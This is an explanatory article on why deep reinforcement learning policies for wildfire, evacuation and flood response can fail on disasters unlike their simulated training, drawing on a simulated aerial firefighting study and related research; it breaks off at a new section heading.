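# The brittleness of deep reinforcement learning in disaster response

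## What deep reinforcement learning does in disaster response

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Each action the network picks changes the situation and produces a number called the reward. Over many thousands of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the network to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes or recommends.

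Researchers have begun to train such policies for wildfires, floods and evacuations. Deep reinforcement learning suits disaster response because responders make a sequence of decisions, and early choices limit later ones. A commander who sends every aircraft to one flank of a fire has none for the other flank an hour later.

Nearly all of this training takes place in simulators, and a policy that does well on simulated disasters may do badly on a disaster unlike them. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026), a study of simulated aerial firefighting, calls this loss of performance "brittleness".

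### A wildfire on a grid

A ten-by-ten grid of cells represents a patch of forest. Each cell is unburnt, burning or burnt out, and fire spreads from burning cells to their neighbours, more readily downwind. Every ten minutes, each of three crews can move one cell in any of four directions, or stay put and fight the fire in its own cell.

The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment: the condition of all hundred cells, the positions of the crews, and the wind. An *action* is one instruction for each crew, so with three crews and five options each, there are 125 possible actions at every step. The *reward* could be minus one for each cell that catches fire during the step. An *episode* is one simulated fire, from ignition until nothing is burning or time runs out.

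In principle, the policy could be a table with a row for every state. But the cells alone have 3<sup>100</sup> possible arrangements, a 48-digit number and far too many to store in a table, so a neural network is used instead. It takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each action. Because similar states tend to produce similar outputs, the network also gives an answer for fires that never came up in training, though that answer may not be a good one.

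Training does not aim at the largest reward in the next ten minutes. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come in the episode, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The choice of γ, which sets how much the future counts, can change what the crews do. Suppose they can either attack the nearest flames or walk ahead of the fire and make a stand at a stream. If they attack the flames, the fire burns two new cells in each of the next four steps and then dies, for a total of eight. If they go to the stream, it burns four cells in the first step and one in the second and then stops, for a total of five. With γ at 0.99, the returns are about −7.9 for the flames and −5.0 for the stream, so training favours the stream. With γ at 0.3, they are about −2.8 and −4.3, so training favours the flames.

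Çetinkaya and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.99 with ten-minute steps, so a loss one day ahead still counts for a little under a quarter as much as the same loss now.

### One round of training

The network's weights start out random, so the crews move aimlessly. The simulator lights a fire and passes the state to the network. The program draws an action from the network's probabilities, and the simulator advances the fire and the crews by ten minutes and returns a reward and a new state. This repeats until the program has recorded a large batch of steps. Nobody labels the right actions, so the algorithm uses only the rewards to adjust the weights. It makes actions that turned out well more probable in the states where they occurred, and the others less probable.

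In the firefighting study, Çetinkaya and colleagues trained a neural network to coordinate ten aircraft: five seaplanes and five battery-powered craft that take off vertically. Every ten minutes, the network receives 69 numbers describing the fire, the weather and the fleet, and assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a line of suppressant around the fire. In each round of training, 128 copies of the simulator run in parallel and record 144 decisions each, for a total of 18,432 steps. The algorithm goes through these steps five times in small batches, adjusting the network 120 times in all, and the simulators then restart with the updated network. After 150,000 simulated fires, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network.

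The usual algorithm for adjusting the policy is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from each state, then makes actions that did better than the estimate more probable and those that did worse less probable. PPO also clips each update, so that changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction (20 per cent in the firefighting study) on a single batch brings no further benefit in the training objective. This keeps a few lucky fires from overturning the policy.

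Researchers use simulators because deep reinforcement learning needs far more disasters than the world provides. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports more than 350 major weather-related disasters worldwide in 2025. One coordinator in the firefighting study needed 150,000 fires, most of them in the same two places used for all the coordinators. Even a long historical record would not be enough, because it contains only the results of decisions people made. Trial and error also requires seeing the results of other decisions, including terrible ones, and nobody may let a real town burn to see them. A simulator can supply as many fires as computing time allows, but the policy then learns from simulated fires, including whatever the simulator gets wrong.

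### Helicopters, buses and charging trucks

*Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (Mathur, Bellary Manjunath and colleagues, 2026) describes FireCastRL, the published system most similar to the grid above. FireCastRL combines a forecasting model with a deep RL policy. The forecasting model uses weather data to estimate whether a fire will start at a given place. If the risk passes a threshold, the system models the terrain there from real elevation, land-cover and wind data, starts a simulated fire on a grid of 240 by 160 cells, and has the policy fly one helicopter to fight it. The policy can move the helicopter in four directions or drop water. It receives the last four maps of the fire, the helicopter's position, and a signal for whether the cell below is burning. It earns reward for putting out cells, holding back the fire and staying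 near the front, and loses reward for delay, fire growth and hovering over burnt ground.

After 300,000 training steps with PPO, the helicopter had settled into circling the flame front. In the comparison that Mathur and colleagues report, 1,529 cells burned under the trained policy, which made 18 drops, and 4,931 burned under a hand-written rule, which made 47. The rule drops water without observing the fire, so the result shows that observing the fire helps. It doesn't show how the policy would fare against a competent pilot, and the figures appear to come from a single run of each. The discount factor of 0.95 gives a reward a hundred steps away about 0.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The policy's reported run lasted 410 steps, so most of the fire's later course has almost no weight in the decisions made at the start.

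In evacuation by bus, each step of an episode is a step in drawing up a plan. Lischka and Kulcsár (2026), in *GREAT-EER*, train a network to plan routes for a fleet of buses with a fixed number of seats and a fixed time, say two hours, to bring people to a shelter. A bus collects passengers at several points, returns when it is full, and goes out again if time allows. Each action picks the next stop, and an episode ends with a complete set of routes. The reward is the number of people the buses bring in, assuming everyone else leaves by car. The problem is NP-hard, so exact methods can become far too slow as the number of stops grows. The trained network produces routes in fractions of a second. On test cases built from San Francisco's road network, Lischka and Kulcsár compared its plans with those of an exact solver and found them close to the best possible.

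Speed is the best argument for using deep reinforcement learning in evacuation planning. The heavy computing happens before the emergency, so a planner can then test hundreds of scenarios in an afternoon, such as how many buses it would take to carry 60 per cent of a district. A slower exact solver might do just as well for a plan written in advance, but it might be too slow during an evacuation, when roads are closing.

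*Dynamic Deployment of Mobile Charging Trucks During Natural Disaster Evacuation* (Ma, Bian and Ozbay, 2026) addresses a newer problem, which is that drivers of electric cars fleeing a hurricane may have to queue at charging stations while the storm approaches. Trucks that carry batteries and chargers can shorten the queues if they go to the right stations. The goal is to reduce risk exposure, which is the hazard per person multiplied by the number of people waiting, summed over all stations and the whole evacuation. A multi-agent version of PPO trains each truck to choose its station from local observations, with a critic that helps coordinate the fleet during training. A separate model predicts travel times and plans the trucks' routes.

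This system differs from the others in two ways. Its simulator, which Ma and colleagues built with data from Hillsborough County, Florida, makes chargers fail at random, so the policy is trained on breakdowns before an evacuation. During the evacuation, the system compares current queues with similar situations from its earlier simulations and continues to adjust the policy.

In tests with altered charging demand, the system cut average risk exposure by up to 71.1 per cent. When chargers or roads failed, the cut was between 39.3 and 60.5 per cent. Both figures are relative to an evacuation with no trucks, so they include the benefit of having trucks at all. A more useful comparison is with three other dispatch methods, including a simple heuristic and repeated optimisation over a moving time window. The system did better than all three, and its lead grew as the failures got worse. All of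 this, including the "online" part, took place in the simulator.

### Policies that act and policies that recommend

The same network can act or recommend. The policy acts if its output goes straight to a vehicle or a dispatch system, where a bad choice takes effect at the next step, and it recommends if its output goes to an officer who decides what to do with it. Ma and colleagues design for something close to the first case, a closed loop that takes in fresh data and sends out truck assignments. FireCastRL flies its helicopter only in simulation and gives responders a report with the predicted fire, the simulated drops and suggested evacuation advisories.

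When a policy recommends actions, an officer has the chance to catch its mistakes. But the officer may also follow one recommendation, ignore the next and carry out a third half an hour late, and the policy then has to continue from states that its own choices would never have produced. Training usually leaves this out, because every action in the simulator takes effect.

The clearest case of a policy meant to recommend actions comes from Venice. When a storm surge threatens the Lido, the long island between the lagoon and the sea, duty officers follow the city's emergency plan. The plan requires an alert when the forecast water level reaches 110 centimetres and an evacuation at 150, and leaves five other measures, including sandbags, road closures and shelters, to the officer. In *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels*, Sano, Casagrande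 and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with PPO to choose among those five and time them, hour by hour, on replayed tide-gauge records from 1983 to 2024. The policy was not given a water level at which to act. It learned from a reward that falls with the share of residents in flooded zones and, at lower weights, with needless evacuation and the cost of crews.

Sano and colleagues then tested it on 18 storm periods that they had kept out of training. They measured exposure in person-hours, where one person-hour is one person spending one hour in a flooded zone.

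| Way of completing the plan | Average exposure per storm period (person-hours) |
|---|---|
| Mandatory measures only | 2,424 |
| Best of 300 simple rules | 308 |
| Learned policy | 262 ± 26 |

The gap between the last two rows is within the statistical uncertainty, and the outcomes were identical on 16 of the 18 storms. The winning rule is simply to lay sandbags once, when the twelve-hour forecast reaches 120 centimetres. In a test with uncertain forecasts and limited sandbags, the rule did slightly better than the policy, at 645 person-hours to 673.

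The policy learned from outcomes alone to make a move that the researchers could also find by searching through simple rules. This is an achievement for the training method but a weak case for using the network, since officers can't check a network the way they can check a rule on a card. Sano and colleagues explain that one zone accounts for 90 per cent of the exposure and the simulator places the sandbags, so each storm has one good move and both methods find it. Harder cases might show a difference between the methods. Tests with emergency managers are still to come.

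### What agencies use in late 2026

The AI that disaster agencies use mostly predicts and describes. Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries and cyclones up to 15 days ahead, maps the edges of active wildfires in 34 countries, and detects earthquakes through Android phones, as Matias and Brandt report. CLARKE, a tool from Texas A&M University, turns drone images into maps of damaged buildings and roads within minutes, a job that used to take 18 to 24 hours. Responders used it after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on it by November 2026, according to Texas A&M (2026). CLARKE also helps crews find routes around damaged roads, which is close to giving advice, but none of these tools is a policy trained with deep RL to choose the response.

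Published accounts describe such policies only in research projects. A recent one is Lokab, which Fraunhofer's *AI Models for Crisis Management* (2026) introduced on 1 December. Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German network of institutes, are using reinforcement learning to develop automated response strategies for civil-defence logistics, for use when roads and other infrastructure are badly damaged.

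The market is much larger than this short list suggests. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 AI products that could help American emergency managers, 53 per cent of them for the response phase. They did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform, and they judge that most state and local emergency offices are in the earliest stages of adoption. Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection, which a hurricane can disrupt.

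Buyers have reason to be careful about demonstrations. In an interview for *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026), Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the US professional association for emergency managers, warned that vendors often rely on "controlled scenarios and clean data". The same warning applies to a policy that has been tested only in simulation.

Such a policy can fail in two separate ways. It may not work in conditions that its training did not include. The crews on the grid may handle every fire in a steady west wind and lose the whole forest when the wind turns. Its designers may also have rewarded the wrong thing. If one of the hundred cells holds a village, a reward of minus one per burnt cell gives the village the same value as a cell of scrub, and a well-trained policy will give up the village to save two cells of scrub, whatever the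 wind. Training on more varied fires may help the policy handle a change in wind, but it will not correct the reward.

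## Why a policy fails on a disaster unlike its training

In the ten-by-ten grid example, the policy directing the crews was trained only on fires in a steady west wind. When the wind blows from the north, it still issues a full set of orders every ten minutes, and they look no different from those of any other day. Training scores a policy only on the fires it contains, so this policy was never rewarded for responding differently to an unfamiliar wind.

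### An average over the training fires

Let θ stand for one particular disaster, with its own map, starting point and weather, and let Λ(θ) be the share of training episodes in which it occurs. Λ is the *training distribution*. If V(π; θ) is the return that policy π can expect in disaster θ, training searches for the policy with the highest average:

J(π) = Σ Λ(θ) V(π; θ), summed over all disasters θ

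If a policy fails every time on a type of fire that makes up one in a thousand training episodes, and loses one point of return each time, its average return falls by only 0.001. A type of fire that never occurs in training doesn't affect the average at all. Two policies that act alike on every training fire therefore get the same score even if they act completely differently in a north wind, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them.

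The network still produces an output in the north wind, but nothing in training makes that output sensible. In the firefighting study, for example, Çetinkaya and colleagues give their network 69 inputs, three of which identify the place, with a one for the current place and zeros for the others. If a policy is trained in a single place, the other two inputs are always zero, so the algorithm never adjusts their weights. If one of those inputs switches to one in a new place, weights that still have their random starting values affect the output.

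A high probability on one action does not show that the state is familiar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers built from ReLUs, a very common type of artificial neuron, almost always give high-confidence answers far from their training data. A policy that chooses among 17 tactics has the same form as a classifier. The firefighting network uses another type of neuron, so the proof does not cover it, but it was not trained to be less confident in unfamiliar states.

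### How errors compound

In a fire, each action changes the state the policy faces next, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph an image classifier sees. If the policy sends a crew to the wrong flank, ten minutes later it faces a fire with an undefended flank, which it may never have seen in training. Its next choice is then more likely to be wrong, and the state that follows is even less like those it was trained on.

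A small chance of reaching an unfamiliar state at each decision adds up over a long episode. A simulated fire in the firefighting study can last 24 hours, or 144 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1 per cent chance of taking the policy outside the states familiar from training, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 76 per cent (1 − 0.99<sup>144</sup>). At 0.1 per cent per decision, it would still be about 13 per cent. These rates are invented, and a real policy may return to familiar states.

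The best-known result on the cost of such errors concerns *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps:

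cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The copy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of roughly ε at each. After that, it may be in states the expert never demonstrated, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying T, ε and T gives a bound of T²ε on the extra cost. With 144 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost could be as high as 21, compared with about 0.14 if each mistake affected only its own step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

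The bound applies to a copy trained only on the expert's states. Ross and colleagues made the loss grow linearly with the number of steps by letting the copy act, recording the states it reached, and having the expert supply the right action for each. This works when the expert could recover from a single mistake within a few steps. If one mistake can destroy the town, the loss may still grow with the square of the number of steps.

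Deep RL trains a policy on the states its own actions produce, including those its mistakes lead to, so the quadratic bound does not describe its errors on familiar disasters. The policy loses this advantage on an unfamiliar disaster because it has practised recovering only from the mistakes it made in training. No theorem gives the rate at which errors grow in that case, but they can compound in the same way.

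How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a policy trained to copy an expert outputs continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn only from recordings. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can policies trained on expert recordings that cover a wide enough range of states. When a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, the error grows at most polynomially. This seems to favour designs like the firefighting coordinator, which chooses from a set of tactics and leaves the flying to other software.

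Training a policy on the states it visits also has a weakness, because as the policy improves, it stops trying odd actions and sees a narrower range of situations. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates the effect in a small maze, where an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. An agent trained with PPO takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so it can choose the goal from its position alone, and the network can ignore the signal it saw at the start.

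The researchers then added a patch of ice that made the agents slide from one path to the other. Performance dropped because agents on the "wrong" path could no longer choose the right goal. The original maze also let agents switch paths, but they had stopped doing so by the end of training. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, lists five other studies that report evidence of it. An officer who follows only some of a policy's recommendations can have the same effect as the ice, because the policy may end up in situations its own choices would not have led to.

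### Shortcuts and wrong goals

The agents in the maze had learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. Testing on more scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut works on those too.

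In deep RL, a policy that learns a shortcut can end up pursuing a different goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a policy keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its reward was for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin in random places, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents went for it much more reliably.

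This fault differs from valuing a village the same as scrub, because the reward was correct throughout. Suppose the reward values a town correctly, but the town lies downwind in every training fire. Protecting the town and fighting the downwind edge then earn the same reward. If a later fire creeps towards the town against the wind, the policy may skilfully fight the downwind edge while the town burns. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable policy can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal. An officer may also find it harder to notice, since every aircraft is busy and every drop hits burning ground.

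A few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one may not be enough to stop a policy from learning the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to training for the best average score across levels. Training never finds the perfect policy, so its average always falls short of the best possible. They proved that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than this shortfall, a policy with the wrong goal can still pass as well trained. In two of their three maze games, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other environments.

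### Why easy fires teach little

If almost any action puts the fire out, the results rarely differ from what the critic expected, and PPO has little to go on.

For an episode that ends in success or failure, researchers measure this with *learnability*, p(1 − p), which is the variance of the outcome when the policy's current success rate is p. It peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, falls to about 0.01 when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

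This pattern has been measured, though most clearly in language models trained to solve problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that when a model had solved a problem between one and six times in eight, it gained 0.16 to 0.18 by its next visit to that problem. At the two extremes, the gains were only 0.05 and 0.02.

Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for what happened in the easier of their two training locations, where even random tactics contained 88 per cent of fires. That success rate gives a learnability of 0.11, which falls to 0.02 once a policy contains 98 per cent. The formula is only approximate here because their reward measures damage rather than containment, but most of their fires end either with little damage or with an escape. Easy fires also go out early, so a policy trained on them gets little practice with large ones.

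A fleet that always loses also learns nothing, so making every fire harder does not solve the problem. Selecting training levels automatically can also fail. In tests on simulated navigation, *No Regrets* (2024) found that one popular selection method filled its store with levels that the agent already solved 85 per cent of the time on average. Those levels had a mean learnability of 0.01.

### What a disaster can change

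| Shift | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A fire starts outside the area where every training fire began | The first state is already unfamiliar |
| Weather and terrain | Hot, dry wind in a steep valley | The same action has a different effect |
| Missing sensor data | A broken wind gauge sends a zero | The policy responds to still air |
| Lost equipment | Smoke closes the airport | Orders to the aircraft have no effect |
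| Human behaviour | Residents refuse to leave, or all leave at once | Roads and shelters fill in ways the simulator never produced |
| Several at once | A storm cuts power, roads and phone lines | Familiar problems combine in an unfamiliar way |

Some of these shifts are invisible to the policy. The only information the firefighting network receives about each aircraft is its position, so a seaplane with a broken engine looks the same as one waiting on the runway, and the policy will keep giving it tactics. Training with breakdowns would help, as it does for the charging trucks in Florida, but the network would also need an input that shows which aircraft have broken down.

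Moving to a new place usually changes several conditions at once. In the Californian training scenario, the wind direction varies between 330 and 60 degrees and the aircraft set out an hour after ignition. In the Pyrenees, the wind direction varies between 270 and 330 degrees and the aircraft set out after half an hour. The two ranges share only 330 degrees, so a policy trained in one place has almost no experience of the other's wind directions, and it also faces a new map.

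Çetinkaya and colleagues tested changes in ignition point, weather and location. They left tests of lost aircraft, closed airports and delayed data for later work. Their simulator assumes perfect information and aircraft that follow every order.

Combinations of disruptions are the hardest to cover in training. Ten possible disruptions, each either present or absent, can combine in 1,024 ways, even without varying their timing or severity. In real disasters, disruptions also tend to occur together because they share a cause. For example, the wind that drives a fire can also ground aircraft and bring down power lines.

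### Perfect in training, dangerous in new levels

An early experiment showed that a policy can fail even without a distribution shift, because it trained on too few examples. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents that had met a danger in training would avoid it in new levels drawn from the same distribution.

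The researchers first tested agents on five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one cell of lava. Agents gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for stepping on the lava. They trained for a million episodes with DQN, an older method in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Agents could perform perfectly on their training grids and still walk into the lava on new ones, and the standard agent did so even after training on 1,000 grids. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made this significantly less common. So did adding a second network to block actions it classified as dangerous, but with more than 100 training grids, the blocking also stopped the agent from solving some new grids.

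OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, then trained agents with PPO on a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle. It used 10, 25, 50 or 200 training levels and tested the agents on 1,000 new ones. Again, perfect play on a small set of training levels did not guarantee safety on new levels. This time, combining five agents into an ensemble did not significantly reduce falls into the lava. A jump lasts about five steps, and the agent can't change course in mid-air. The group suspects that combining the agents' votes at each step broke up sequences of moves that only work as a whole.

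The ensemble was more useful as a warning. Each of the five agents estimated the return still to come, and Kenton and colleagues used the average and spread of these estimates to predict a catastrophe, so that a person could step in. For agents trained on ten levels, adding the spread improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. The agent is usually already in the air one step before the lava, so the spread was most informative when it was too late to act on it. A person might have more time in a slower emergency.

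### What has changed since 2019

Some newer training methods search for levels where the policy has the largest *regret*, meaning the gap between its return and the best possible return on that level, instead of drawing levels at random. An agent that always runs to one corner of the maze has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods find such levels and train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with small regret on every possible level stays close to the best achievable return, however the mix of levels changes. In the maze where ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of telling levels, all of their regret-based methods needed only 1 per cent.

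The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet in disaster response. It covers only levels that the simulator can generate, and it requires the reward to be correct even in rare levels. The method also requires the best possible return, which usually has to be estimated. In the most complex of the three games, poor estimates made one regret-based method do worse than ordinary random training.

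*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a single policy that flies a racing drone around tracks that were not in its training, both in simulation and on real hardware, with no further adjustment. Its designers trained it on many different tracks in parallel and switched tasks automatically during training. This is strong evidence that policies don't have to fail on new tasks. But a disaster is much harder to vary than a racetrack. A designer can generate any number of tracks by moving the gates, but has no full list of what can go wrong in a hurricane.

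Many methods still fail when conditions differ severely from training. *VIGOR* (2026) tested policies on simulated robot tasks after changing how the scenes looked. Under the harder changes, returns for most existing methods fell to near zero, while the paper's new method had the highest returns at every level of difficulty.

Methods for measuring how well an agent generalizes have developed more slowly than methods for training one. Reliable conclusions require tests in many new environments, which takes substantial resources, and *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) finds that how to measure generalization has had "surprisingly little attention". It proposes mathematical conditions that a correctly generalizing agent should satisfy, and counts the states in which an agent breaks them. Most of the standard tests are video games or robot tasks, according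 to *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning in building control, and it is unclear whether progress on them carries over to other fields. A policy's score on new mazes would give a fire service little information about how it will perform in an unfamiliar valley.

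## How policies perform on unfamiliar disasters

The firefighting study by Çetinkaya and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of how a disaster-response policy performs in a place where it wasn't trained. The researchers trained three policies with the same algorithm, aircraft and number of simulated fires, and changed only where the fires burned. They then tested every policy in every place, including one where none had been trained.

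### Three policies and three places

The simulator comes from the German Aerospace Center, and each map covers ten kilometres by ten. The five seaplanes each carry 1,300 kilograms of suppressant and can fly for seven hours, but they need a long stretch of open water to refill. The five battery-powered aircraft each carry 360 kilograms and fly for 27 minutes on a charge, but they can refill from a pond. The policy can assign 17 tactics. Sixteen of them combine one of four things to protect, one of two ways to follow the fire and one of two ways to drop the load. The seventeenth is to help build a line of suppressant around the fire. Each aircraft then picks its own targets. An episode ends when the fire is contained, when it leaves the map, or after 24 hours.

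The two training places are Palisades, modelled on the Californian town that burned in January 2025, and a small town in the Pyrenees with an invented fire. In both, the fire starts at a random point inside a zone of four square kilometres. The "Palisades policy" and the "Pyrenees policy" each trained on 150,000 fires in the place it is named after. The "two-place policy" trained on the same number, 44 per cent of them in Palisades and the rest in the Pyrenees. A third place, the Aegean island of Salamis, was used only for testing.

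The researchers compared these policies with two baselines. The first, random tactics, gives every aircraft a new randomly chosen tactic every ten minutes. The second, a fixed rule, has the seaplanes protect urban areas and the battery-powered aircraft protect water sources for the whole fire. For each place, the researchers generated 1,000 test fires. Every policy and both baselines fought the same fires, with the same starting points and weather, so no policy could do better just by facing easier ones.

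### Moving a policy to a new place

| Policy or baseline | Fires contained in Palisades | Fires contained in the Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Palisades policy | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Pyrenees policy | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The Palisades policy contained nearly every fire in the Palisades but only about one in sixteen in the Pyrenees. Most of that drop occurred because the Pyrenees fires are harder to contain, since the containment rate for random tactics fell almost as far. The fleet is too small for most of the Pyrenees fires, and even the policy trained there contained fewer than two in ten.

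A policy's lead over random tactics is a fairer measure of brittleness. The Palisades policy led by 10.2 percentage points in Palisades but only 0.7 in the Pyrenees. The Pyrenees policy led by 10.0 points in the Pyrenees and 7.6 in Palisades. Most of the advantage gained by training in the Pyrenees, the harder setting, carried over to Palisades, but almost none carried over in the other direction.

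The study's main measure is a score between −1 and 1, which falls as damage rises and loses a full point if the fire leaves the map. Most fires end either close to 1 or below zero, so the average score mostly reflects how many fires the fleet contained.

| Average score over 1,000 fires | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades policy | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Pyrenees policy | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
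| Two-place policy | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Pyrenees policy performed worse in Palisades than the Palisades policy, letting 45 of the 1,000 fires escape compared with 19. The paper is inconsistent about whether the two policies' scores differ significantly there. They do not according to one passage, but the table of statistical tests gives p = 0.0012, and a later passage matches the table. The table is the better source because it also gives the size of the difference and its margin of error. The paper is similarly inconsistent about the Pyrenees, where one passage puts the Palisades policy level with the fixed rule, but the table shows that the rule did significantly better (p = 0.0072).

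The Palisades policy came last on Salamis. After 150,000 training fires, it scored 0.381, below random tactics at 0.420 and the fixed rule at 0.588. One possible reason is that random tactics keep changing, so a bad order lasts only ten minutes, whereas a policy that misreads the island can repeat the same bad order all day. Çetinkaya and colleagues report no significance tests for Salamis, so the small gap to random tactics may be due to chance. The gap to the fixed rule is 0.207, larger than the difference between any two policies in the Pyrenees.

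An agency that saw only the Palisades results would have chosen the wrong policy. The Palisades policy looked slightly better there than the Pyrenees policy, and its loss to a two-line rule elsewhere could not have been predicted from its 98.1 per cent record.

### Was it the easy fires?

Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy for policies to learn good tactics there. The results fit this explanation, but also others. Besides difficulty, the two training locations differ in wind, terrain, vegetation and the time before the aircraft set out. With only one easy location and one hard one, nobody can tell which difference mattered. The Salamis results don't settle the question, because no policy was trained there. A cleaner test would be to train a new policy in Palisades under hot, windy weather, which makes the same map much harder, and then test it in the Pyrenees.

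Untrained weights on the inputs that identify the location may also have disrupted the Palisades policy in the Pyrenees. But the Pyrenees policy has the same problem in Palisades, and all three policies have it on Salamis. Two of them still performed well, so the untrained weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The study reports only one training run for each policy, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Training starts from random weights and uses randomly drawn fires, so a second run with the same settings would produce a different network, which might behave differently. The statistical tests compare particular networks on many fires, so they can show that this Pyrenees policy beats this Palisades policy, but not that training in the Pyrenees usually produces a better policy than training in Palisades. The difference of 0.404 between the two on Salamis would probably remain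 if training were repeated, but differences of one or two hundredths might not.

The fixed rule is also a weak baseline. In Palisades, it did no better than random tactics. Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it is a single static rule, that they did not check it against what experts do, and that they may be underestimating simple rules. A commander would change tactics when the wind turned. Çetinkaya and colleagues also did not search for a better rule. Sano and colleagues did so for the Venice floods, where a simple rule did about as well as the trained network. Perfect information and aircraft that always follow orders may have made all the scores higher than they would be in practice.

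### Training in both places

The policy trained in both Palisades and the Pyrenees did about as well as each specialist in the place where that specialist was trained, although only half of its training steps came from each place. It scored 0.973 in Palisades, compared with 0.972 for the specialist, and 0.018 in the Pyrenees, compared with 0.017. Over both sets of fires, it scored 0.495 and the Pyrenees policy scored 0.480 (p = 0.033), and almost all of the difference came from Palisades. It also had the highest score on Salamis.

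The results therefore strongly support the two-place policy over the Palisades policy, but only weakly support it over the Pyrenees policy. Its lead of 0.015 over the Pyrenees policy comes from one training run each and could easily disappear in a repeat. In practice, training on two places means nobody has to guess in advance which single place would work well. Before these tests, an agency might well have picked Palisades because it replicates a real fire.

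Performance also depended on how training combined the two places. In the main experiment, half of the simulators ran Palisades fires and half ran Pyrenees fires throughout training. Çetinkaya and colleagues also tried training in one place and then the other, with the same total number of fires.

| Training schedule | Palisades | Pyrenees | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both places at the same time | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.495 |
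| 25,000 fires in Palisades, then 125,000 in the Pyrenees | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.482 |
| 75,000 fires in Palisades, then 75,000 in the Pyrenees | 0.941 | −0.006 | 0.467 |

The researchers suspect that the network partly forgot Palisades while it trained in the Pyrenees. The scores are consistent with this: after training on 75,000 fires in Palisades and then 75,000 in the Pyrenees, the policy scored 0.941 in Palisades, no better than the 0.943 of the Pyrenees policy, which had never trained in Palisades. An agency that keeps retraining a policy on its most recent disaster could run into the same problem.

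### A familiar place with a different fire

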